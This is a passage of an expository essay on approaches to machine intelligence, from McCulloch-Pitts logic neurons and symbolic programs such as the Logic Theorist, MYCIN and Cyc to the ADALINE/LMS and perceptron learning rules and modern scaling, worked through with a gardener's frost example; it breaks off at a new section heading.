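# Brute-force scaling and analog, probabilistic approaches to machine intelligence: from Boolean logic to continuous distributions

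## What Boolean logic, continuous weights, probability and brute force mean

Machine intelligence is the ability of machines to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about what this requires. Some wrote programs that manipulate true-or-false statements by rule. Others built machines that adjust continuous quantities until they fit a set of examples. Still others wanted explicit probabilities, or hardware that computes with physical quantities such as voltage and tolerates some noise. The leading systems of 2026 were built by applying a general learning method with enormous amounts of data and computing power, which people often call brute force. Most of these terms have more than one meaning, and a fair part of the disagreement comes from switching between meanings.

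### True, false and the all-or-none neuron

Boolean logic deals with statements that are either true or false, and builds new statements from them with AND, OR and NOT. "A AND B" is true only when both parts are true, "A OR B" is true when at least one is, and "NOT A" is true only when A is false. For example, a gardener's rule of thumb might be that there will be frost tonight if the sky is clear AND the wind is NOT blowing.

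In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts applied this logic to the brain in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, and that it fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active together, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the junctions between cells and that the wiring never changes. A firing neuron then represents a true statement, and a silent one represents a false statement.

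A cell with inputs from neurons A and B computes A OR B if one incoming pulse is enough to fire it, and A AND B if it needs two. In both cases the output comes one time step late. NOT is more awkward, because a cell that computed NOT B alone would have to fire with no incoming pulses. If A excites the cell and B inhibits it, the cell computes A AND NOT B. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net without loops can represent a statement only if that statement is false whenever all its parts are false. Keeping input A always on solves the problem, since A AND NOT B then equals NOT B. A loop of cells that keeps itself firing, once an outside pulse has started it, can supply that input.

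They applied the method to a sensory illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while one that stays longer feels only cold. In their net, the cell for "cold" fires if the skin's cold receptor fired one step ago AND two steps ago. The cell for "warm" fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, OR if the cold receptor fired three steps ago AND NOT two steps ago. A single pulse from the cold receptor therefore fires the "warm" cell but not the "cold" cell.

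Real neurons are more complicated than the ones McCulloch and Pitts described. The philosopher Piccinini (2004) argues that they simplified neurons so that logical inferences would map onto nerve pulses, and he doubts that anyone would defend the simplification today in its original form. McCulloch and Pitts knew about some of the complications. They attributed short-term changes in a neuron's responsiveness to continuous changes in its threshold, and claimed only that some fixed all-or-none net would behave in the same way.

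In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that some finite network of these neurons can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. He also saw that such descriptions can be hard to give. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with only shading and no outline, and the description gets longer and vaguer as these cases are added. Triangles are a tiny part of what the eye sorts by likeness. Von Neumann thought it possible that the wiring of the visual brain is itself the simplest description of what that wiring does. If so, nobody will ever write the rules out, and the wiring has to come from something other than written rules.

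### Weights, training and loss

A rule can come from examples. Suppose the gardener now predicts the night's lowest temperature in degrees Celsius. She takes the temperature at sunset, subtracts 8, adds 5 times the fraction of the sky under cloud, and adds 0.5 for every metre per second of wind. If it is 6 degrees at sunset, with a fifth of the sky under cloud and a wind of 1 metre per second, she gets 6 − 8 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so she predicts frost. The multipliers 5 and 0.5 are weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each input counts. A little cloud changes the forecast a little, whereas under the Boolean rule she had to decide whether such a sky was "clear". Each morning she can compare her forecast with the thermometer and adjust the weights if it was wrong. This is called training, and it tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the data. ADALINE,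 a machine from 1960, learned in much this way.

A neural network consists of layers of such weighted sums, with each sum passing through a simple curve or threshold before it feeds the next layer. A modern language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token *i* is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

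### Four contrasts that come apart

"Boolean against continuous" sounds like a single dispute. It hides at least four, and a system can take either side in each of them.

One distinction is whether things come in degrees. "The sky is clear" is true or false, while "a fifth of the sky is under cloud" gives a degree of cloudiness.

Probability expresses how uncertain a conclusion is. If the gardener's diary records 50 clear, still nights and frost on 40 of them, she can put the chance of frost on the next such night at 80 per cent. The conclusion is uncertain, but it concerns a true-or-false matter, because in the morning there will either be frost or not. Her weighted sum, by contrast, gave a graded answer, −0.5, with no indication of uncertainty.

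The gardener may write the Boolean rule "clear AND NOT windy" herself, but a program could also learn it from her diary. She could also choose the weights 5 and 0.5 by hand. Learning does not require continuous quantities, though they make it much easier.

The last contrast is between analog and digital hardware. An analog machine represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a current or the angle of a turning disk, while a digital machine represents it by digits. Von Neumann explained the practical difference in terms of noise. An analog multiplier produces the product plus a small random error. A digital machine also introduces an error, because it has to cut the 20-digit product of two 10-digit numbers back to ten digits, but this error is much easier to reduce. He estimated that analog machines could reach a precision of one part in 1,000 easily and one in 100,000 with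 great difficulty, but could not reach one in a million. A digital machine can be made more precise by adding decimal places, and going from ten places to eleven makes it only 10 per cent bigger.

All-or-none signals can also carry graded information. In von Neumann's example, a nerve signals pressure by how often it sends identical pulses, perhaps 125 a second under high pressure and 71 under lower pressure. This is inefficient, since counting to a million takes a million pulses but only 20 binary digits. It is also safer, because losing a pulse hardly changes the count, while one wrong digit can make the number badly wrong. Von Neumann did not think anything was completely digital, either. The relays and vacuum tubes in the computers of his day were continuous devices that engineers used only in the range where they switch fully on or off.

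A present-day language model computes with graded weights that are learned in training rather than written by hand, outputs probabilities, and runs on digital hardware. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026. The Kimi model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to compute any one token. For each next token, the model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of 163,840 entries, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, and the software then draws one at random with those probabilities. The released model stores its weights in groups of 32, with 4 bits per weight, so each "continuous" weight can take at most sixteen levels.

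The randomness in a model's answers comes almost entirely from the random draw, with very little from the chips. Digital processors can still give slightly different results from one run to the next if the software adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote special software to prevent this, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training and operation that repeat bit for bit. Digital formats can also fail when numbers grow too large for them. In an experiment in *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026), a model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens ran on a 16-bit number format whose largest value is about 65,504. The model's scores exceeded that limit, and the loss rose from about 9 to more than 18 within 2,000 steps. Giving every token the same probability would have produced a loss of 12.5.

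### Von Neumann's doubts about formal logic

Von Neumann's 1948 lecture also contains an early complaint about building a theory of thinking machines on Boolean logic alone. He said that formal logic deals with "rigid, all-or-none concepts" and has very little contact with mathematical analysis, the study of continuous quantities, which he considered the most successful part of mathematics. Logic had to rely instead on combinatorics, the mathematics of discrete arrangements, which he considered the hardest part. A theory of digital machines seemed bound to face the same difficulty.

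Von Neumann expected it to escape because of two practical limits on machines. A logician accepts any finite proof, even one that nobody could carry out in a lifetime, but a machine has to finish in time, so the length of the chain of operations matters. Every component also sometimes fails. Von Neumann reckoned that a fast computer might perform 10¹² operations on a typical problem. Engineers of the day considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed about once in 10⁹ operations. At that rate the computer would make about a thousand errors per problem, and any one of them might spoil the whole result. A realistic theory would therefore have to treat each AND and each NOT as an operation that nearly always works. It would involve small probabilities and the tools of mathematical analysis, and would come close to Ludwig Boltzmann's form of thermodynamics, which von Neumann saw as the branch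 of physics nearest to a measure of information.

This forecast was wrong about everyday computing. Von Neumann himself went on to design reliable machines out of unreliable parts, and manufacturers made components so dependable that most programmers never think about an AND operation failing. The mathematics of neural networks did turn out to be continuous and statistical, but the reason has little to do with broken relays. Smooth quantities let a training program calculate which way to adjust each weight.

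### Two kinds of brute force

The length of the chain also limits brute force in its older sense of exhaustive search, which means trying very many possibilities. A thief who tests one setting a second will open a bicycle lock with four dials in under three hours, since there are only 10,000 settings. Ten dials would take him up to 317 years. When a chess program tries its own moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, the number of possibilities grows in the same way.

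The newer sense of brute force is scaling, which means training a general method with more data, more weights and more computing work, or compute. DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, compute grows roughly a millionfold in ten years.

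A search program does its computation while it answers, and people must specify the legal moves and what counts as a win. Scaling moves the computation into training, which produces weights that nobody wrote. The distinction has blurred since language models began to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller V4 model, with 284 billion weights, comes close to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to produce more of this reasoning, though it still does worse on knowledge and on the hardest multi-step work. The longer reasoning adds computation at the time of answering, as search does, but training has shaped how that computation is used.

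### What "human level" can mean

Whether brute force is enough depends on what it has to match. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and a Go program that can't read can beat every living player. Human-level performance on a single task is common and fairly old. The open question is whether brute force can reach human level on many tasks at once, and the answer depends as much on which people are used for comparison as on which tasks are chosen.

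*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects definitions that differ widely. One requires a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person, another a machine that equals the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a scale that starts with "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, followed by "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th. The restriction to skilled adults matters because the median professional translator, for example, is far harder to match than the median adult, who may speak only one language.

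Two frameworks try to define breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, rather than the pooled knowledge of all experts, and gives equal weight to ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and mathematics. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) would rank a system against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, separately for each of ten mental faculties. Under this scheme, a high average does not make up for a weakness, because a system that falls below the median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work.

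These choices can reverse the conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of 57 per cent, including zero for storing new long-term memories. A few months later, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, whose argument Johnson summarises, set out three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best language models had already passed the first two and did not require the third, which few humans would meet.

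Both of those tests measure skill. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge and experience. If two students play the piano equally well, but one took a hundred lessons and the other took a thousand, the first counts as more intelligent. A machine with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge could be highly skilled at many tasks and have very little intelligence in this sense. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* applies the idea to interactive puzzles, where the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

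A more radical objection is that "human level" defines nothing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls it a sociological comparison because people differ enormously and nobody has fixed the tasks or the resources. This seems right as a point about formal definitions. The objection is weaker against a measurement that specifies its group and tasks and, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, gives people and machines the same instructions and tools. They also warn that a model can perform very differently on the same task from one attempt to the next, so one success or failure is weak evidence. This warning applies to any system with randomness in its output.

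## The case for logic and symbols

Symbolic AI programs reason by applying written rules to symbols that stand for things and facts. Several founders of symbolic AI believed that people think this way too. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) turned this belief into the physical symbol system hypothesis, which states that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

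A symbol in their sense is a physical pattern, for example in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to affect the thing or to behave in ways that depend on the thing. For example, a library's record of a book designates the book if the computer refuses a second loan while the record shows the book as out. Some expressions must also designate processes that the system can carry out, as when a computer runs a stored program.

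They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to have intelligence of human scope. They accepted that the hypothesis might be false. They supported it by citing the growing range of working programs, as well as programs that imitated people thinking aloud over puzzles. They also pointed out that nobody had a rival theory of comparable precision, though this argument would hold only until someone produced one.

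The definition is so broad that Newell and Simon remarked on its resemblance to all general-purpose computers. A neural network on a digital chip therefore runs inside a physical symbol system, and its successes could count as evidence for the hypothesis. Newell and Simon wanted a stronger claim about how an intelligent machine is organised. That claim has content only if the machine reasons by manipulating the symbols that stand for things like books or germs, but a single weight in a neural network usually stands for nothing in particular.

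The computer scientist John McCarthy had already chosen logic as the language for the symbols. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in logic and deduce what to do. In its example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the desk and the car are both at home, that he can walk around the home, and that he can drive around the county, which contains the airport. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport. Four decades later, *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) still described logical AI in these terms.

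The sentence about driving covers every pair of places in the county, including places nobody had in mind when writing it, and it applies equally well to a trip to the dentist. Anyone can read the deduction and find the faulty step, and can correct the program by adding a sentence, without knowing how the rest of it works. The method is also exact. Newell and Simon's example was the equation AX + B = CX + D, which a program solves by subtracting CX and then B from both sides and dividing by A − C. The answer is as correct for numbers in the billions as for 2 and 3, and only the case A = C needs separate treatment.

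### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw first tried the method on logic. Their program, which they described in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first checked whether it could produce the theorem by substituting expressions for the variables in a known one. If not, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and tried to prove A. It could also chain implications. To prove "A implies C" using the known theorem "A implies B", it tried to prove "B implies C". Each new problem could lead to others, and the program added every theorem it proved to its stock of known theorems.

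The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports that one of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own. But the program was slow, taking 12 minutes to prove that if "P OR Q" is false, then P is false. Its builders defended its use of heuristics, or selective rules of thumb, by estimating that a procedure that generated proofs automatically, without heuristics, would need thousands of years to prove the same theorem.

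The logician Hao Wang, in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, showed that they had picked a bad procedure for comparison. His own procedure, which he programmed in the summer of 1958, looks for a way to make the theorem false. In the example, this would require NOT (P OR Q) to be true and NOT P to be false. The first condition makes both P and Q false, and the second makes P true. P cannot be both, so there is no counterexample and the theorem holds. The program proved this theorem in about three seconds on an IBM 704, a different computer from the Logic Theorist's. It proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, mostly spent reading input and printing.

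Wang wrote that his rivals had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". His program manipulated symbols just as theirs did, so its better results showed a weakness only in their way of searching. He also accepted that partial strategies would be more useful in areas such as number theory, which have no efficient general procedure.

### The doubling of cases

Symbolic programs ran into trouble in those areas. The gardener's frost rule has two true-or-false statements, "clear" and "windy", which give four cases. If she adds "the soil is wet", there are eight, because each old case splits into one with wet soil and one with dry. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ cases, and this growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer that checks a billion cases a second needs about a second to check every case for 30 statements, about 37 years for 60 and about 37,000 years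 for 70. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more statements in the same time.

Good procedures skip most of the cases. Wang's procedure splits a problem in two only when the form of the theorem requires it. But with every general method known at the time, the number of cases could still grow explosively on unfavourable problems, and heuristics mostly delayed this growth. For example, a search with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion paths. A heuristic that keeps only three options at each step reduces this to 59,049, but at twenty steps it leaves about 3.5 billion.

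Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence consists in avoiding search. They reported that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that a master may rely on some 50,000 stored patterns. They also thought brute-force search was unlikely to produce good chess, but chess programs later proved them wrong. A change of viewpoint can remove the need to search. For example, 31 dominoes can't cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners have the same colour. Showing this by trying every arrangement would take far too long. Newell and Simon admitted that little work had been done on how a program might find such a viewpoint for itself.

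### MYCIN

In the 1970s researchers turned from general reasoning to stored knowledge, which looked more manageable. They built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field as rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake back to the rule that caused it. A group at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis.

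One of its rules was about *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

If the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but puts only 0.8 on growth without oxygen, MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by 0.6 to get 0.48. It drops the rule if the lowest value is 0.2 or less. Another rule may give 0.7 for *Bacteroides* because the infection seems to have entered through the gut. Each favourable rule removes a share of the remaining doubt. The 0.7 leaves a doubt of 0.3, and the first rule removes 48 per cent of that, which brings the total to 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.844.

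MYCIN applied its rules backwards, like the Logic Theorist. To find out whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and then checked whether their conditions held, asking the doctor when no rule could help. If the doctor wanted to know the reason for a question, MYCIN could display the rule it was trying to apply.

Certainty factors were a compromise made when many AI researchers thought real probabilities would require too many numbers. They became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. The arithmetic treats each rule as separate evidence, so two rules that rest on the same underlying fact can make a conclusion seem better supported than it is.

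MYCIN still did well. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had taken part. They found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, and the student scored 30 per cent.

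The best of the Stanford specialists scored 62.5 per cent, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so it is fair to conclude that the program performed about as well as good specialists. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable germ, but the doctors often managed this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough. Ten cases is a small sample, and everyone worked from written summaries. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

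### Exceptions, and skills without words

People had to do a good deal of work to produce those summaries. MYCIN's rule mentions a rod-shaped organism, but somebody had to recognise the rod under a microscope. The program could apply its rules only once people had put what they saw into words. This may explain how Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the expert-systems movement, could claim that a few hundred rules match a professional, while Newell and Simon reported that programs for vision, speech and robot movement were far below human level.

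The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that people recognise patterns partly by cues at the edge of awareness. Chauvet also describes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1988 distinction between knowledge that people put into rules so they can pass it on and check it, and an individual's skill and intuition, which don't serve those purposes and may not be expressible in language. An interviewer can't extract a rule that the expert has never formulated. People recognise von Neumann's triangles, for example, far more easily than they can describe them.

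Knowledge that people can state is also hard to encode in logic because it has exceptions. "If you drop a cup, it lands on the floor" is true unless somebody catches it, there is a table underneath, or it hangs on a string. If a program stores the rule without exceptions and is then told that somebody caught the cup, it can prove both that the cup is on the floor and that it isn't. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. The programmer can write in exceptions, but the list has no natural end, and the program has to rule out every one before it can conclude that a dropped cup landed on the floor.

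McCarthy and others designed logics in which a program assumes that nothing is abnormal without evidence to the contrary. These logics help, but two such assumptions can conflict, and somebody then has to decide which takes priority. McCarthy still held in 2000 that human-level logical AI would need extensions to the way logic is used.

The AI pioneer Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, saw a more basic problem. Robots could assemble intricate machinery in a factory, because a factory limits what can happen, but they could not help with housework. Everyday reality, he wrote, is "too disorderly to represent in terms of universally valid 'axioms'". Minsky had spent much of his career on symbolic programs and did not want to give them up. He thought they were far better than the neural networks of the day at systematic search and at managing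 goals within goals. He wanted systems that combined both approaches.

### Cyc

The obvious reply was that the programs didn't know enough. To parse "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" correctly, a computer needs to know that there are fruit flies but no time flies. In the early 1980s Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, set out to supply such knowledge by hand. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes his project, Cyc, whose name is short for encyclopedia. Lenat estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of common knowledge. After that, he expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

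Cyc grew to 30 million rules and never reached that point. Its builders found it impossible to keep the whole body of knowledge consistent, which is the problem of the cup on a very large scale. They divided it into contexts that only had to be consistent internally, so that vampires could exist in a novel but not in biology. In 1994 the project moved from the industry consortium that had funded it to a private company, which continued to develop and license it.

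Cyc was only one design, so its failure doesn't prove that no collection of rules would be enough. Still, after decades of work, it had not met the clear prediction that it would learn from books and newspapers. Language models eventually did learn that way, without a hand-written list of everyday facts.

### The bust, and what outlived it

Cyc began during a boom in AI. The showpiece was XCON, a program that started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for DEC computers into workable configurations. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project brought in government money, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promised Congress military uses such as self-driving vehicles.

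Communications of the ACM reports that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Part of the cost probably came from exceptions, since each new product needs new rules and someone has to check how they interact with the old ones. Relational databases, which also went from university laboratories to start-ups, became standard in the same years.

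DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, after budget cuts and disappointing results, and moved its money towards numerical computing. Cheap computers displaced expert systems and later gave neural networks the computing power they needed, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

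Much of the method carried on under other names. In the 1990s, companies kept automating decisions with written rules, which they called business logic, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Network security also relied on rules, and research on constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions simultaneously, found wide industrial use. The logician Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, adds that logic is used to check hardware and software designs, and that a growing number of mathematicians write their proofs for the proof checker Lean. In all of these uses, people can state the rules completely and need answers that are exactly right.

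## The case for adjustable continuous weights

When nobody can write down the rules, a designer may still have examples of what the rules should do. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) considered a machine that has to predict the next digit in a binary stream from the last 24. The complete solution in Boolean logic is a truth table that lists the best prediction for each of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible runs of 24 digits. A hundred recorded examples fill at most a hundred entries, and logic alone doesn't determine the rest. Even with a full table, an engineer would have to design a circuit that reproduces it.

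Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff replaced the table with a linear threshold unit. To predict the next digit, the unit multiplies each of the 24 earlier digits by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts a one if the total is above zero. It has only 25 adjustable numbers. Each example can change all of them, and so can affect the predictions for millions of runs that nobody has recorded.

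This economy rules out most truth tables, because in a weighted sum each digit pushes the prediction in one direction by a fixed amount, whatever the other digits are. Widrow and Hoff accepted the restriction because a machine can usually find the best function of this kind without trying them all.

### Seventeen knobs and a meter

Their machine, ADALINE, was about the size of a lunch pail. The operator set a picture on a 4-by-4 array of toggle switches, each of which supplied +1 or −1. Each switch had a knob that controlled its weight. A seventeenth knob controlled the weight of a constant +1 input, which shifted the threshold. A meter showed the weighted sum, and the operator read the yes or no from it because the machine had no threshold device.

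To train ADALINE, the operator set a pattern, moved another switch to the correct answer and read the error, which is the correct answer minus the weighted sum. The operator then turned all 17 knobs by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so that each knob removed a seventeenth of it and the error on that pattern fell to zero. Correcting the error on the next pattern disturbed the earlier result a little, but after many patterns the errors became small and stayed small. Widrow and Hoff wrote that the routine "requires no thought on the part of the operator".

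In one experiment they trained the machine on six patterns, all versions of the letters T, G and F. The meter was supposed to read +60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F, so a single weighted sum had to separate three categories. All the weights started at zero, and the patterns came in random order. After each training step the experimenters read the meter for all six patterns without adjusting the knobs, and added up the squared errors. The theory predicted that the distance of the weights from their best settings would shrink to about 37 per cent of its previous value every 17 patterns, and they took their learning curve as confirmation.

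### The LMS rule, worked by hand

The knob-turning routine is a case of the LMS rule. Call the inputs *x*ⱼ, the weights *w*ⱼ and the correct answer *d*. The weighted sum *s* is the total of all the products *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, and the error *e* is *d* − *s*. If there are *m* weights and every input is +1 or −1, the rule is

new *w*ⱼ = old *w*ⱼ + *α* · *e* · *x*ⱼ / *m*

where *α* is the share of the error that one step removes. It was 1 in the routine above. For inputs of other sizes, the sum of their squares takes the place of *m*. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, give 0.1 to 1 as the practical range for *α*. Above 1 the rule overcorrects, and from 2 upwards the weights may never settle.

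The rule works because the squared error *e*² changes at the rate −2*ex*ⱼ as *w*ⱼ changes, so moving each weight in proportion to *ex*ⱼ is a step downhill. The machine already has both *e* and *x*ⱼ. Averaged over all the patterns, the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights. Its graph is a bowl, normally with a single lowest point, and it has no higher local minimum where the weights could get stuck. According to Widrow and Lehr, the rule had been in use for several months before anyone noticed that it followed the slope of this bowl.

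The gardener's frost rule is a small example. The sky input is +1 for clear and −1 for cloudy, and the air input is +1 for still and −1 for windy. The correct answer is +1 for frost, which in this example comes only on clear, still nights. The three weights, for the constant, the sky and the air, start at zero. With *α* = 0.75, each weight changes by a quarter of the error, up or down according to its input.

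| Night | Correct answer | Weighted sum | Error | New weights (constant, sky, air) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, still | +1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Clear, windy | −1 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.06, −0.06, 0.56 |
| Cloudy, still | −1 | 0.56 | −1.56 | −0.45, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Cloudy, windy | −1 | −0.95 | −0.05 | −0.46, 0.34, 0.18 |

On the clear, windy night the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the correct answer is −1. The error is −1.25, a quarter of which is about −0.31. The constant and the sky had inputs of +1, so their weights fall by 0.31. The air had an input of −1, so its weight rises by 0.31.

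With the final weights, the sums for the four kinds of night are 0.06, −0.31, −0.62 and −0.99. Only the sum for the clear, still night is above zero, so the unit now computes AND, although nobody wrote that rule into it. More passes with smaller steps would take the weights towards −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Three weights can't match these four targets exactly, so even at the bottom of the bowl every error has a size of 0.5, but all four answers are right.

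### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt worked on a similar machine at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he presented it as a probabilistic model of how the brain stores and organises information. The hardware version, the Mark I Perceptron, had 400 photocells as its input, and electric motors turned its knobs. Fixed random wiring connected the photocells to a layer of threshold units. Learning changed only the weights between these units and the output.

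Rosenblatt developed his learning rule independently of the LMS rule, at about the same time. His rule calculates the error after applying the threshold, so if the yes-or-no answer is right, no weight changes, however narrow the margin. If the answer is wrong, the rule adds each input to its weight when the answer should have been yes and subtracts it when the answer should have been no. On the gardener's four nights, with zero counted as a yes, the rule makes three corrections and ends with weights of −1, 1 and 1. These are twice the weights the LMS rule approaches, so they give the same line between frost and no frost.

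The two rules don't always agree. Suppose the only input is the number of hours of clear sky, and the diary has four nights with 0, 1, 2 and 9 hours and frost on all but the first. Any threshold between 0 and 1 hour classifies every night correctly. But the weighted sum with the smallest squared error is 0.14 + 0.12 × hours, which is above zero even at 0 hours and so wrongly predicts frost on the first night. The nine-hour night causes this error, because a steeper slope would push its sum far beyond +1, and squared error counts an overshoot as heavily as a shortfall. *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices* (McGahan and Treado, 1964) describes the same failure in ADALINE.

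Rosenblatt's rule can't fail in this way, since mathematicians have proved that it finds a perfect division whenever one exists. When none exists, though, it never stops changing the weights and often leaves them at poor values, even if other values would produce few errors. The LMS rule settles near a reasonable compromise, which is usually more useful for noisy data because they seldom allow a perfect division. Weights can also be set without correcting errors. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, calculates them from probabilities.

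### How many examples training needs

Widrow and Hoff also worked out how much data their machine needed. They defined the misadjustment *M* as the extra errors that result from training on too few patterns, divided by the errors that the best possible weights would make. For a machine with *n* inputs and one constant, which trains on the same *N* patterns over and over until its weights settle, they derived

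*M* = (*n* + 1) / *N*

They tested the formula on noisy 3-by-3 pictures of the letters X, T, C and J. They made 25 versions of each letter by flipping squares at random, with a tenth of all squares wrong, and the machine had to sort the hundred pictures into two classes. After slow training on all hundred, it made 12 errors. They then reset the weights, trained on ten pictures drawn at random and tested the result on the full hundred. Four such trials gave 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors. The misadjustment, which is the number of errors above 12 as a percentage of 12, was 108, 58, 67 and 133 per cent, an average of 91.5. The formula predicts 100 per cent for nine inputs and ten patterns.

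That is close, though the four trials vary so widely that the formula clearly applies only to averages. The test was also slightly easy because the hundred test pictures included the ten from training. Widrow and Hoff tested their related formulas for training on fresh patterns in many simulations and found them highly accurate over a wide range of patterns and noise.

For this example, the formula predicts 24 errors after training on 10 patterns, 14.4 after 50 and about 12.2 after 500. Each added pattern reduces errors by less than the one before, and no amount of data removes the last 12, which come from the noise and the limits of a weighted sum. Modern scaling laws similarly relate data to performance for much larger machines.

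A misadjustment of 20 per cent seemed acceptable for most purposes, and achieving it takes about five patterns per input. This led to a rule of thumb that training needs several times as many patterns as there are bits in a pattern. For the machine that predicts from 24 digits, 125 examples would be enough, whereas a table would need 16.8 million entries. But the machine can learn only the best *weighted sum* from those examples, which will be useless for some sequences.

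Faster learning also makes the weights less precise. If every pattern is new and each step removes the whole error, the weights keep fluctuating and the misadjustment stays at 50 per cent however long training lasts. Removing half the error at each step cuts the misadjustment to 25 per cent but doubles the learning time.

### Memorising and generalising

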